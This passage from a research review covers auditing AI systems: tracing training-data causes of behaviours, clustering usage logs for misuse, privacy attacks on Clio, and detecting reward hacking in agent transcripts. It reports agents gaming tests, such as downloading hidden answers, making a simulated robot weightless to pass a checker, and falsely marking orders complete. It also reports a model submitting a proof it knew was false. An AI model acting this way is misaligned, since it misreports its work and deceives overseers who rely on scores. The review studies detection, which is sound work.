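Xiao and Aranguri retrained only one model, to remove one behaviour. They did not test whether removing the pairs linked to bold headings or long greetings would change those habits. Repeating the experiment requires the preference data, the checkpoint before DPO and the training recipe, so few other developers could do it on a model of their choice. Ai2 publishes all of these for its OLMo models (Ai2, 2026), but most developers of leading models do not.

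A person also has to interpret the clusters. Xiao and Aranguri leave automating this step to future work and note that the heat maps may contain behaviours they did not recognise.

The researchers also applied the clustering step to OLMo 3 and found a group of harmful role-play prompts. On those prompts, the SFT model gave harmful responses 39.3 per cent of the time and the DPO model 70.0 per cent. Since the prompts came from the cluster, the increase may be smaller on new ones. They did not retrain OLMo 3 without the suspect pairs.

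### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and on which Xiao and Aranguri built their method, start from a named trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic". The trait corresponds to a direction v in the model's activations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for screening training data with it, called the projection difference:

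score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is a training prompt, y is the response in the training data and y′ is the response the model would give before training. Subtracting y′ matters because an example teaches the model little if the model already answers that way. Because y′ comes from the model, the score can flag an ordinary SFT example, whereas the datapoint vector needs a rejected response.

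Influence functions link data with behaviour more thoroughly but take more computation. They use gradients to estimate how the model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference roughly approximates an influence method that targets a trait instead of one test answer. For 1,000 examples, the projection difference took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. Leaving out y′ reduced the 142 seconds to 57.

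They tested the rankings on four sets of fine-tuning data, including bad medical advice and insecure code, each half benign. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the model's "evil" score in every case. Their full influence method worked best, and the approximations that needed less compute matched ordinary influence functions in many settings. Real data rarely contains such a large share of bad examples, so they were much easier to find here than in OLMo 2's preference data.

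Persona vectors are useful for screening a new dataset for known risks, but the auditor has to name the trait first. Nobody would have built a vector for "complies if the request includes a formatting instruction" before knowing about that behaviour. The ranking step in the OLMo 2 case also needs a named behaviour, and only the heat map works without one.

### Finding groups without naming a behaviour

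*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) also looks for unnamed behaviours, but groups training documents by their gradients instead of their activations. The method splits the gradients into 500 components, each representing a change to the model that several documents share. The most coherent components corresponded to tasks such as refusal, arithmetic and trivia questions. Applying a component to the model's weights could raise the share of bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent. This shows that the components can control behaviour, but not that removing a component's documents from the training data would remove the behaviour.

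In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict what a model will learn from DPO before running it. They use SAE features to find concepts that separate accepted from rejected responses. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the predictions account for about 90 per cent of the variation in what the model learns (R² = 0.9). Goodfire sells a product that uses these techniques, so an independent replication would be valuable.

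The researchers applied the method to Dolci, OLMo 3's preference data. They found pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests in fictional settings. After training on other pairs, the model gave many more links to resources on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. Another group led the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although its overall sycophancy scores barely changed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), by contrast, reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubled when OLMo 3 7B went through DPO. The two studies used different tests and partly different models, so both results may be right, but an auditor shouldn't treat either as a general finding about the dataset.

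To test the approach, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as mentioning goblins in 5 per cent of the SFT and DPO examples. About half of the resulting model's responses mentioned goblins. Four corrections, including filtering the data and changing the reward, generally reduced the planted traits substantially. The same kinds of correction worked less well on real faults. They only partly reduced the invented links and could not eliminate the physics flattery.

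### Habits that removal doesn't change

Removing the training examples suspected of causing a habit sometimes does little to reduce it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* examined several habits that appeared after SFT on OLMo 3 data, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. The researchers ranked the training examples with LLM judges, probes, activation-based methods and gradient-based methods, removed the top 10 per cent and retrained. For most habits, none of the rankings worked better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet the model kept telling users that their feelings were valid after 10 per cent of the data was removed.

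The training runs used only about 25,000 examples, so the result may not apply to full-scale SFT. The researchers' best guess is that SFT brings out a general assistant style that the model had already learned, in which case no small group of examples is responsible. Training on programming examples alone brought back many of the same habits. The main exception was refusal, which responded much better to filtering. This is consistent with Xiao and Aranguri, who succeeded in changing when OLMo 2 refuses. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset's average activations to predict its overall effect, including biases that training passes on through innocuous-looking data, instead of looking for responsible examples.

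## Finding misuse and filter errors in usage logs

Usage logs record what users do and how the model responds, so an auditor can search them for misuse and for errors in the filters that should catch it. Most of these filters are classifiers that label one conversation at a time, so they could miss an operation that uses hundreds of accounts even if they label every conversation correctly.

Suppose 300 new accounts each ask a chatbot for search keywords about the same brand of garden shed. A filter that flagged such requests would also flag honest shopkeepers. Once clustering groups the 300 requests, an analyst can check how many accounts sent them and whether they share a template, then decide whether to investigate.

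### Misuse on Claude

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Clio's clusters led Anthropic to remove accounts.

| Misuse | What the analysts noticed | What the investigation established |
|---|---|---|
| Search-engine spam | Many accounts requested keywords on the same topic | The accounts were acting together |
| Explicit role-play | Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure | The accounts were acting together and systematically broke the usage policy |
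| Resold access | Several accounts produced a large amount of suspicious traffic | The accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission |

No single spam request broke Anthropic's usage policy. The role-play requests did, because the policy prohibits using Claude to write sexually explicit content, but Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. Several of the operations also used formats that would have evaded a search for matching strings, but Clio still grouped their conversations because it compares meaning.

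Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. A few authorised members of its Trust and Safety team reviewed the suspicious clusters in a secure environment before it removed any accounts. This review matters because Clio groups conversations by what users request, so banning everyone in a cluster of keyword requests could easily remove honest customers too.

The three cases show that clustering can expose coordinated misuse, but they don't show how reliably it does so. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent or how many accounts Anthropic removed. In a test on invented conversations about harmful topics, Clio matched 84 per cent to the correct topic, compared with 94 per cent for ordinary topics. The researchers attribute part of the difference to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations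 it wrote.

### New features and elections

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected misuse but couldn't predict what kinds. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, then clustered a large sample of the conversations where Claude used this ability. The Trust and Safety team used the results to adjust its safety measures and act against some accounts.

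Before the US elections that year, the team clustered conversations related to politics. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the American political system. Others led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and some account removals. Although the team was searching for unknown harms, most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited.

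### Comparing classifiers with a concern score

Clustering can also reveal which kinds of conversation a safety classifier gets wrong. Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from two weeks in October and November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each one a concern score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (in need of immediate review). For each cluster, the researchers compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged.

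The correlation across clusters was r = 0.71, so a linear fit on one measure accounts for about half the variation in the other (r² ≈ 0.5). Averaging over a cluster removes much of the noise in individual judgements, so the correlation for single conversations may well be lower.

The researchers then inspected the clusters where the two measures disagreed. A low concern score with a high flag rate suggests false alarms, and the opposite suggests misses.

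| Possible error | Conversations |
|---|---|
| False alarm | Advice on résumés and job applications |
| False alarm | Programming questions related to security or networks |
| False alarm | Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters |
| False alarm | Choosing profile pictures |
| Miss | Translations of sexually explicit text |
| Miss | "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence (60% flagged) |
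| Miss | Unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes (31% flagged) |

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that résumés set off the classifiers because they contain many personal details, as attempts to track people often do. Knowing that the false alarms share a subject helps a developer more than a list of individual mistakes, because the developer can better judge which examples to add when retraining the classifier.

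### A model's score as the ground truth

The researchers treat the concern score as the ground truth. They checked it against human ratings of 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84, so the model and the people put the conversations in a similar order. Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of these conversations, and the other half were random. The flagged half is a reasonable test of whether the score can recognise false alarms, but the sample probably contained very few harmful conversations that the tools had missed. If 1 per cent of unflagged conversations were harmful, for example, the random half would include only about one.

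When the score and the classifiers disagree, either could be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. The scoring instructions give possible self-harm as an example of a 4, but a user who talks about self-harm isn't necessarily breaking a rule. Comparing the two also misses errors they share, such as a harmful cluster that both rate as harmless.

The 31 per cent flag rate for role-play doesn't establish the classifiers' recall, which also depends on how many conversations in the cluster broke the rules. If all of them did, the classifiers caught 31 per cent of the violations. If only 40 per cent did and every flag was correct, they caught 31/40, or about 78 per cent. Claude may also have refused to help in some of the conversations the classifiers missed. The audit is a good way to choose which clusters people should review, but estimating an error rate would require people to label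 a random sample from each cluster.

Cluster descriptions can also exaggerate a problem. In 2026, Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside groups design studies with it (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). It warned the groups that descriptions tend to overstate harm, in guidance it later included in the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). One reason is that the prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Another is that Claude will name a problem in every conversation if the question requires one, so it may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

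Anthropic recommends letting the model answer that there is nothing notable, and using fixed categories to estimate how common a behaviour is. It adds that Clio's published accuracy figures come from facets about a conversation's topic. They don't apply to facets about the model's behaviour, which are often the ones an auditor needs.

### Summarising each user's activity

Clio samples conversations from many users, so it can miss a pattern in one user's activity. This became a concern when Anthropic released computer use. Asking Claude to click a button on a website is harmless, but someone who has Claude do it thousands of times may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns by summarising summaries.

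A language model first summarises each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. The model then receives hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. At 300 tokens each, for example, 500 summaries total 150,000 tokens, which fits in one prompt, whereas the original interactions would not.

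The report describes the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions for a reviewer to check. The prompt defines several levels of harm, and the level the model assigns determines which reports people review. It also includes an instruction to flag overtly harmful use that the definitions don't cover. Following this instruction, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions did not explicitly mention.

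Per-account reports and clustering complement each other. If 300 accounts each make two ordinary requests, their reports will look unremarkable, but the requests may form a single cluster. One account's many different requests in support of the same fraud could be spread over dozens of clusters, but its report would bring them together.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using both real activity and internal attempts at misuse. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, for deciding whether the interaction was harmful. Summaries with minor faults counted as good enough.

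There is less evidence about how reliable the reports on users are. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable and measured their precision and recall, but published neither figure. The recall would be hard to interpret anyway, because reviewers read the interactions only if the report suggested a violation. If a report left out the harm, reviewers would have had no reason to read the interactions and find it.

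Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Claude regularly refused prohibited requests.

### Clio's privacy protections

Searching for misuse requires a model to process private conversations. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it relies on four layers of protection to keep private information out of the results:

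1. The model leaves private information out of each conversation summary.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model leaves private information out of the cluster descriptions.
4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. A model rated the text at each stage from 1, for text that identifies a person or a small group, to 5, for text that identifies nobody. They considered a 3, for text that might describe a few thousand people, acceptable. About 10 per cent of the conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions scored 5. The rating model was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, so it seems adequate for obvious cases.

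At 100 conversations per cluster, though, five thousand conversations would produce only about 50 cluster descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6 per cent (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). *Urania* also criticises Clio's guarantee as hard to state formally, because it depends on how well the language model follows its instructions.

### Leaks from quoted text

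*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often cluster summaries leak details when they quote the conversations. Mehta generated 3,000 conversations, each with a 60 per cent chance of containing planted unique strings such as invented email addresses and phone numbers. Of the 54 clusters, 52 contained planted strings, and 50 of those had summaries that leaked at least one.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically deleted anything that looked like an identifier. This eliminated the leaks but reduced the number of published clusters by 41 per cent, to 32.

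The deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings, so this result is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings, and without the deletions most of their summaries would probably have leaked them. The rules would also miss a person described without a name or number. Mehta did not test Clio, which has a model write new descriptions instead of quoting users. The experiment mainly shows the risk of using example conversations as cluster descriptions.

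### Deliberate attempts to extract information

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal private information by adding their own conversations. The tests used a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Each test mixed an invented patient's conversation with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease from the cluster descriptions.

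The researchers repeated this for 100 patients, using four families of language models. The table shows the share of patients whose disease the best version of the attack identified, including guesses, and the share for whom a more cautious version gave any answer. A language model that guessed from only the age, gender and symptom was right for 22 per cent of patients.

| Models used to run Clio | Disease identified | Cautious attack gave an answer |
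|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure of 65 per cent comes from Qwen models, but Anthropic runs Clio on Claude, and the prompts were written for Claude. With Claude models, the cautious attack gave 17 answers, all correct. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that an attacker could be absolutely confident in such answers, but 17 correct answers out of 17 are also compatible with a true precision of about 84 per cent.

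The attack became less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack gave an answer for 26 per cent of patients when there were 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent when there were 10,000 and 2 per cent when there were 100,000. Real research runs use even more conversations. The researchers argue that even a few predictable victims are a serious breach.

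Across the four model families, the cautious attack extracted the disease from 163 cluster descriptions. Most worryingly for Clio's design, the model that does the final privacy check flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that details such as age and gender were common.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as private. A description that gives a user's age, gender and illness may be acceptable on Clio's scale because it fits many people, but it can still reveal the illness to someone who already knows the other details about that user. The researchers also recovered secret software access keys, which are private by any definition, from 56 of 100 invented programming conversations. However, the invented users had asked for the keys to appear unchanged, which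 may have made the summaries more likely to retain them.

### Differential privacy as a defence

The researchers also tested Urania, the version of Clio that guarantees differential privacy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the system, D and D′ are corpora that differ by one conversation, and S is any set of possible outputs. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With Claude models, the precision of the cautious attack fell from 100 per cent on Clio to 65 per cent on Urania with ε = 50, and to 48 per cent with ε = 25. Urania's random noise can put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker can't tell which answers to trust.

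An ε of 25 is a very weak guarantee, since e^25 is about 72 billion. The noise helped in this test, but that setting gives almost no guarantee against other attacks. A smaller ε would give a stronger guarantee, but Urania already covers fewer topics at weak settings.

### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported their findings to Anthropic. The company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring defences, including better filtering of sensitive details and restricted access to Clio.

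The closest public reply is the privacy threat model in the appendix that Anthropic released in August 2026. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It reveals the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would also have to end up in a random sample, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human review.

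Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the three outside groups' results. They identified no one but did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The audit covered only finished clusters, so it did not test what an attacker could do by planting conversations. Annamalai and colleagues add that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design and use it in an attack.

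Random sampling is probably the best protection for a particular person. If a study includes one conversation in 400, a given conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being included, however many others the attacker plants. Sampling gives less protection to someone who discusses the same illness with Claude every day, or against an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is. Clio therefore seems to pose little risk to a particular user at present, but the failure of the final check is a good reason not to publish descriptions that only a model has reviewed.

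### Why safety runs drop the minimum sizes

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, which are two of the four layers. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as a different version of the system, in which a small number of authorised staff can link results to individual accounts.

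A minimum number of accounts per cluster would hide operations that use few accounts. Suppose Clio discards clusters with fewer than 20 accounts, and five accounts resell access to Claude through 10,000 nearly identical conversations. Clio would discard that cluster despite its size. The resold access that Anthropic found involved only "several accounts", so a minimum might have hidden it too. The privacy check could remove other useful evidence, such as the name of a company that scammers are impersonating. Without a link to accounts, Anthropic also couldn't remove the people responsible.

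In exchange, users lose the protection of being part of a large group, because a cluster description may concern only a few people and staff can go from it to their conversations. Access controls then have to provide much of the protection, and outsiders have little way to check how well they work. Mistakes also affect innocent users. If a cluster of résumés looks suspicious, for instance, reviewers may read the applicants' employment histories.

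Research runs can still help find misuse without this loss of privacy. When their results reveal violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, which could then use a safety run to find the accounts. Even safety runs exclude some customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

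## Finding misbehaviour in agent transcripts and training runs

Auditors search agent transcripts for the kinds of fault they look for in chat logs, and also for reward hacking, which means earning a score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that got full marks on a task that required them to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One wrote a program that compared the records, while the other found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and put them into the required format.

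### Why transcripts are harder to cluster than chats

A single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, as the research organisation Transluce notes in *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*. This length exceeds the input limit of many embedding models and makes LLM judges less reliable. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a test in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

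Most of a transcript may also be text that the agent didn't write, such as source code and test results. Suppose this text makes up 95 per cent of each transcript. A toy embedding could then have one number for each software project (0.95 for the project the agent worked on, 0 for the others) and a last number that is +0.05 if the agent cheated and −0.05 if it didn't. Two runs on the same project, only one of which involved cheating, have a cosine similarity of 0.90/0.905, or about 0.99. Two runs that both involved cheating, but on different projects, have a similarity of 0.0025/0.905, or about 0.003. Clustering will therefore group the runs by project, and the imbalance is far worse than in the first section's example with six conversations.

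Misbehaviour may take up only a few steps of a transcript. Zheng and colleagues studied 314 transcripts in which people had confirmed reward hacking. The agents usually worked honestly for a while first. The median first attempt at hacking came 60 per cent of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76 per cent. An auditor who checks only the beginning and the final answer could easily miss the hacking.

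### Preparing the transcripts

The auditor should first check that the transcripts contain the necessary evidence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes missing context, such as instructions, actions or outcomes, as the most common obstacle. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and also warn that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence. For example, it may show that an agent deleted a file but not whether the agent had permission.

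The usual remedy for the other problems is to cluster short descriptions of what the agent did instead of the transcripts. A language model reads each transcript, in pieces if necessary, and notes any relevant behaviour and where it occurred. One note might be "step 41: changes the expected answer in a test", and another, from a different project, "step 212: makes the test program skip a failing test". An embedding model would probably place these two notes close together, because they leave out the code that made the transcripts so different. Anthropic's hierarchical summaries of computer use shorten long records in a similar way.

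*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Docent, a tool for analysing agent transcripts. In one example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model checks each transcript separately for attempts to open files that don't exist, and describes what the agent was looking for and why. A later step clusters these descriptions by cause. Transluce's *Search and clustering* suggests filtering the transcripts first, for instance by searching only failed runs for problems with the agent's software environment.

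Docent can also link each result to the passage that supports it. This matters more for agents than for chats, since nobody can quickly check an unsupported claim about a 200,000-token transcript.

The question put to the model determines what it looks for, as with Clio's facets. People disagree about what counts as sycophancy, for example, and *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that Docent can turn a loose description of a behaviour into detailed rules for a judge. These rules are suited to detecting known behaviours, but discovering new ones requires a broader question, such as why the agent failed. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* reports that Docent revealed that GPT-4o began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task, a behaviour an auditor would be unlikely to list in advance.

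### Developers' reviews of training transcripts

Reward hacking is especially worrying during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The model can therefore learn to repeat a trick that works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes using Clio and Docent to review a sample of model behaviour from several stages of training. The review found reward hacking and tasks that Anthropic had accidentally made impossible.

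One task was to prove that the following holds for all real numbers:

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

If x, y and z are all −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is −3 × (−3 + 3) = 0, so the claim is false. Claude found this counterexample in its reasoning and concluded that no proof existed. It still submitted a plausible-looking proof, without mentioning the counterexample.

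The final answer alone would have looked like an ordinary failed proof. The reasoning showed two faults, one in the training task and one in the model's honesty, which need different corrections. Anthropic doesn't give the sample size or the share of transcripts with either fault, so the case shows only that such a review can find these faults.

Cheating is also a problem for organisations that test models, because it inflates the scores they publish. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built AI tools to find cheating in transcripts of its evaluations. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends wider use of such tools.

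### Changes during a Diplomacy training run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared SAE features with language-model summaries as ways to find out what changes during training. They trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. At each training step, the model played several groups of 16 games, and the advantage of game i was its reward minus the average of its group:

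Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/16) Σⱼ Rⱼ

Training made the model's choices in games with a positive advantage more likely.

For the SAE method, the researchers split each transcript (about 50,000 tokens) into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens and ran them through a separate model, Gemma. They counted latents only in the agent's own output, to exclude tool output, and looked for latents whose activity rose or fell over training. A language model then grouped related latents, such as those for empires, royal titles and Napoleon.

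For the other method, a language model summarised each game in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed sets of 36 summaries from the same training step into about 10,000 tokens per set. This left an average of about 280 tokens per game. A second model read all the condensed summaries and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

The SAE method mostly found details of style. For example, the agent increasingly played the part of an emperor, with a sharp rise at step 13. Other changes involved dividing the map into spheres of influence, correcting itself mid-thought and switching to foreign languages. The summaries showed broader changes, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany and fewer mistakes with tools.

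Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses by giving three LLM judges a pair of 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came first or last. A hypothesis passed if it made the judges significantly more accurate. Three experts also said whether each hypothesis was clear enough to apply and whether they wanted to explore it further.

| Source of the hypothesis | Passed the judges' test | Experts found it helpful | Experts found it clear |
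|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of latents | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |
| Single latents | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |

The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In each pair, the researchers chose one passage because it showed the behaviour, and they took it from the stage of training linked to the behaviour in the hypothesis. A judge who has read the hypothesis can choose that passage and be right even if the behaviour was equally common in both stages. The test therefore mainly measures whether the judge can recognise a behaviour in 250 tokens. Such short passages also put the summaries at a disadvantage, since a plan to betray an ally may take a whole game to become apparent. The correlation with the training step is better evidence that behaviours changed, and keyword counts supported it in the case of the emperor.

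Only some of the hypotheses helped people tell early passages from late ones. In a study with 32 participants, the hypothesis about spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the one about imperial role-play raised it by 35. The hypothesis about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several pairs of passages contained no foreign language. Experts had rated the hypotheses from the summaries most helpful, but only one of these, the focus on Germany, raised accuracy (by 41 points). Each hypothesis got only about 15 responses, so these figures are rough, but they show that experts' approval is a poor guide to usefulness.

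Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses from groups of latents to an untrained agent's prompt, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 from ten games with the hypotheses and ten without, but that p-value fits 20 games per condition. With ten, it would be roughly 0.06, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The most relevant finding for an auditor is that a fault in the reward can spread to behaviour that was never rewarded, which an auditor who checks only the rewarded actions would miss. The agent received 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases, so fifty messages earned the same 1 point as capturing a supply centre, the kind of territory that decides the game. Using SAE latents, the researchers found that the agent had learned to send duplicate messages. While reading these cases, they noticed that it had also begun to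 write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Keyword searches confirmed both habits.

The researchers also had a second training run, which never improved. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, but from step 6 they differed in a latent that was active when the agent correctly used the tool for ending a phase. This difference might have given three steps' warning. But the researchers already knew which run had failed when they looked for it, and a simple count of tool calls would probably have revealed it too.

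### Judging transcripts in groups

Once a transcript looks suspicious, someone has to decide whether it contains reward hacking. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether to compare transcripts or rate them one at a time. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested both methods on 517 transcripts of programming sessions, 249 of which contain no reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers reviewed them. In one example of reward hacking, the agent extends a time limit instead of making slow code faster.

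Several models judged the transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45 per cent with single transcripts and 63 per cent with groups. Most of the improvement came from moving to groups of five.

These rates are easy to misread, and the paper itself describes the higher one as the share of hacks detected. By its own definition, the detection rate is the macro F1 score, the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked transcripts and one for honest ones. Each is

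F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the full benchmark, a judge that never flagged an honest transcript would score 45 per cent if it caught only one hack in eight, and 63 per cent if it caught 35 per cent of hacks. Tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent, so GPT-5.2's result with single transcripts is very poor and its result with groups is only moderately good.

Comparing transcripts may help a judge recognise normal behaviour. In support of this explanation, the models got better at identifying the type of hack when honest transcripts made up a larger share of the group. Grouping may also make a judge more likely to flag transcripts in general, because a group suggests that at least one contains a hack. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged transcripts singly, it never flagged an honest one but missed most hacks, and it gained the most from groups, 34 percentage points. Auditors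 who judge transcripts in groups should therefore include some groups with no hacks, to check whether the judge wrongly flags an honest transcript.

Deshpande and colleagues also read a sample of the judges' mistakes. The judges often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or because the agent had openly described what it was doing. They also dismissed hacks as merely bad engineering. Instructions to the judge can address the first two errors directly, but a more explicit prompt didn't correct the third.

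Groups of ten were the largest that fit within several models' 200,000-token limit. Longer transcripts would need summarising first, and the summary might leave out the hack.

### Evidence missing from the transcript

Zheng and colleagues got much worse results from transcripts alone. They gave a language model the task description, the agent's transcript and the result, and asked three times whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model was right 36.4 per cent of the time. By majority vote, it missed 65 per cent of the hacks and flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest runs. The paper gives the sample as 40 transcripts from 26 tasks, but no split of 40 transcripts gives whole numbers of errors at those rates. A sample of 40 hacks and 40 honest runs would, with 26 missed hacks and 25 honest runs flagged.

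The researchers conclude that a transcript doesn't contain enough signal for reliable detection. But the judge was right only about 36 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right about half the time, so something in the transcripts apparently misled it. For example, honest agents may have mentioned loopholes they didn't use, while dishonest agents may have used them with ordinary-looking commands.

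BenchShield, the researchers' own system, adds evidence from the computers that run the evaluation, such as where the score came from. It reached a verdict on 126 of the 144 runs and was right on 121 of them, or 96 per cent. Counting the other 18 runs as failures lowers its accuracy to 84 per cent. Many of the 144 runs were replays of known hacks or of a task's official solution, so the gap between 36 and 96 per cent probably overstates how much the extra evidence helps.

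Some transcripts do contain clear evidence if the judge looks in the right place. One agent had to write a program that would make a simulated robot walk, jump and run. Its program also made the robot almost weightless, and a comment in the code called the altered robot "checker-friendly". The tampering happened only when the test ran the program, after the agent's last action. A list of the agent's actions would show only that it had written the file, so the extraction step should also cover the contents of submitted files.

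### Separating hacking from honest failure

An agent can get a high score for unfinished work through an honest mistake as well as by cheating. Kezendirane built a simulated task to tell the two apart. The agent must process a list of orders, and its visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. The table shows three ways to get the same score when six orders are required.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders correctly processed | Score after undoing the trick |
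|---|---|---|---|
| Processed all six, three of them wrongly | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Processed three and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Processed three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column distinguishes mistakes from tricks. Kezendirane replayed each run, restored any required orders the agent had removed or cleared any unsupported completion marks, and recalculated the score. The first row has no such changes to undo.

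The judges then rated 60 runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B. One prompt listed the two tricks as the only forms of manipulation, while the other defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress and gave the same tricks as examples. The AUC measures how well the ratings separate hacking attempts from honest failures that had inflated scores.

| Judge | Prompt | Hacking attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
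|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two tricks only | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General definition | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two tricks only | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | General definition | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | – | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing Llama's prompt only traded missed hacks for false alarms, while the stronger model was better at separating hacks from other attempts. The evidence is thin, with only 14 attempts and a 95 per cent interval of 0.66 to 0.93 around the AUC of 0.80. Two fixed rules, one for each trick, beat every model, so an auditor who already knows a trick should write a rule for it.

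### How task design affects the results

The three studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. The strength of the judge can't explain the disagreement, since GPT-5.2 is a much more capable model than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| | Deshpande and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Kezendirane |
|---|---|---|---|
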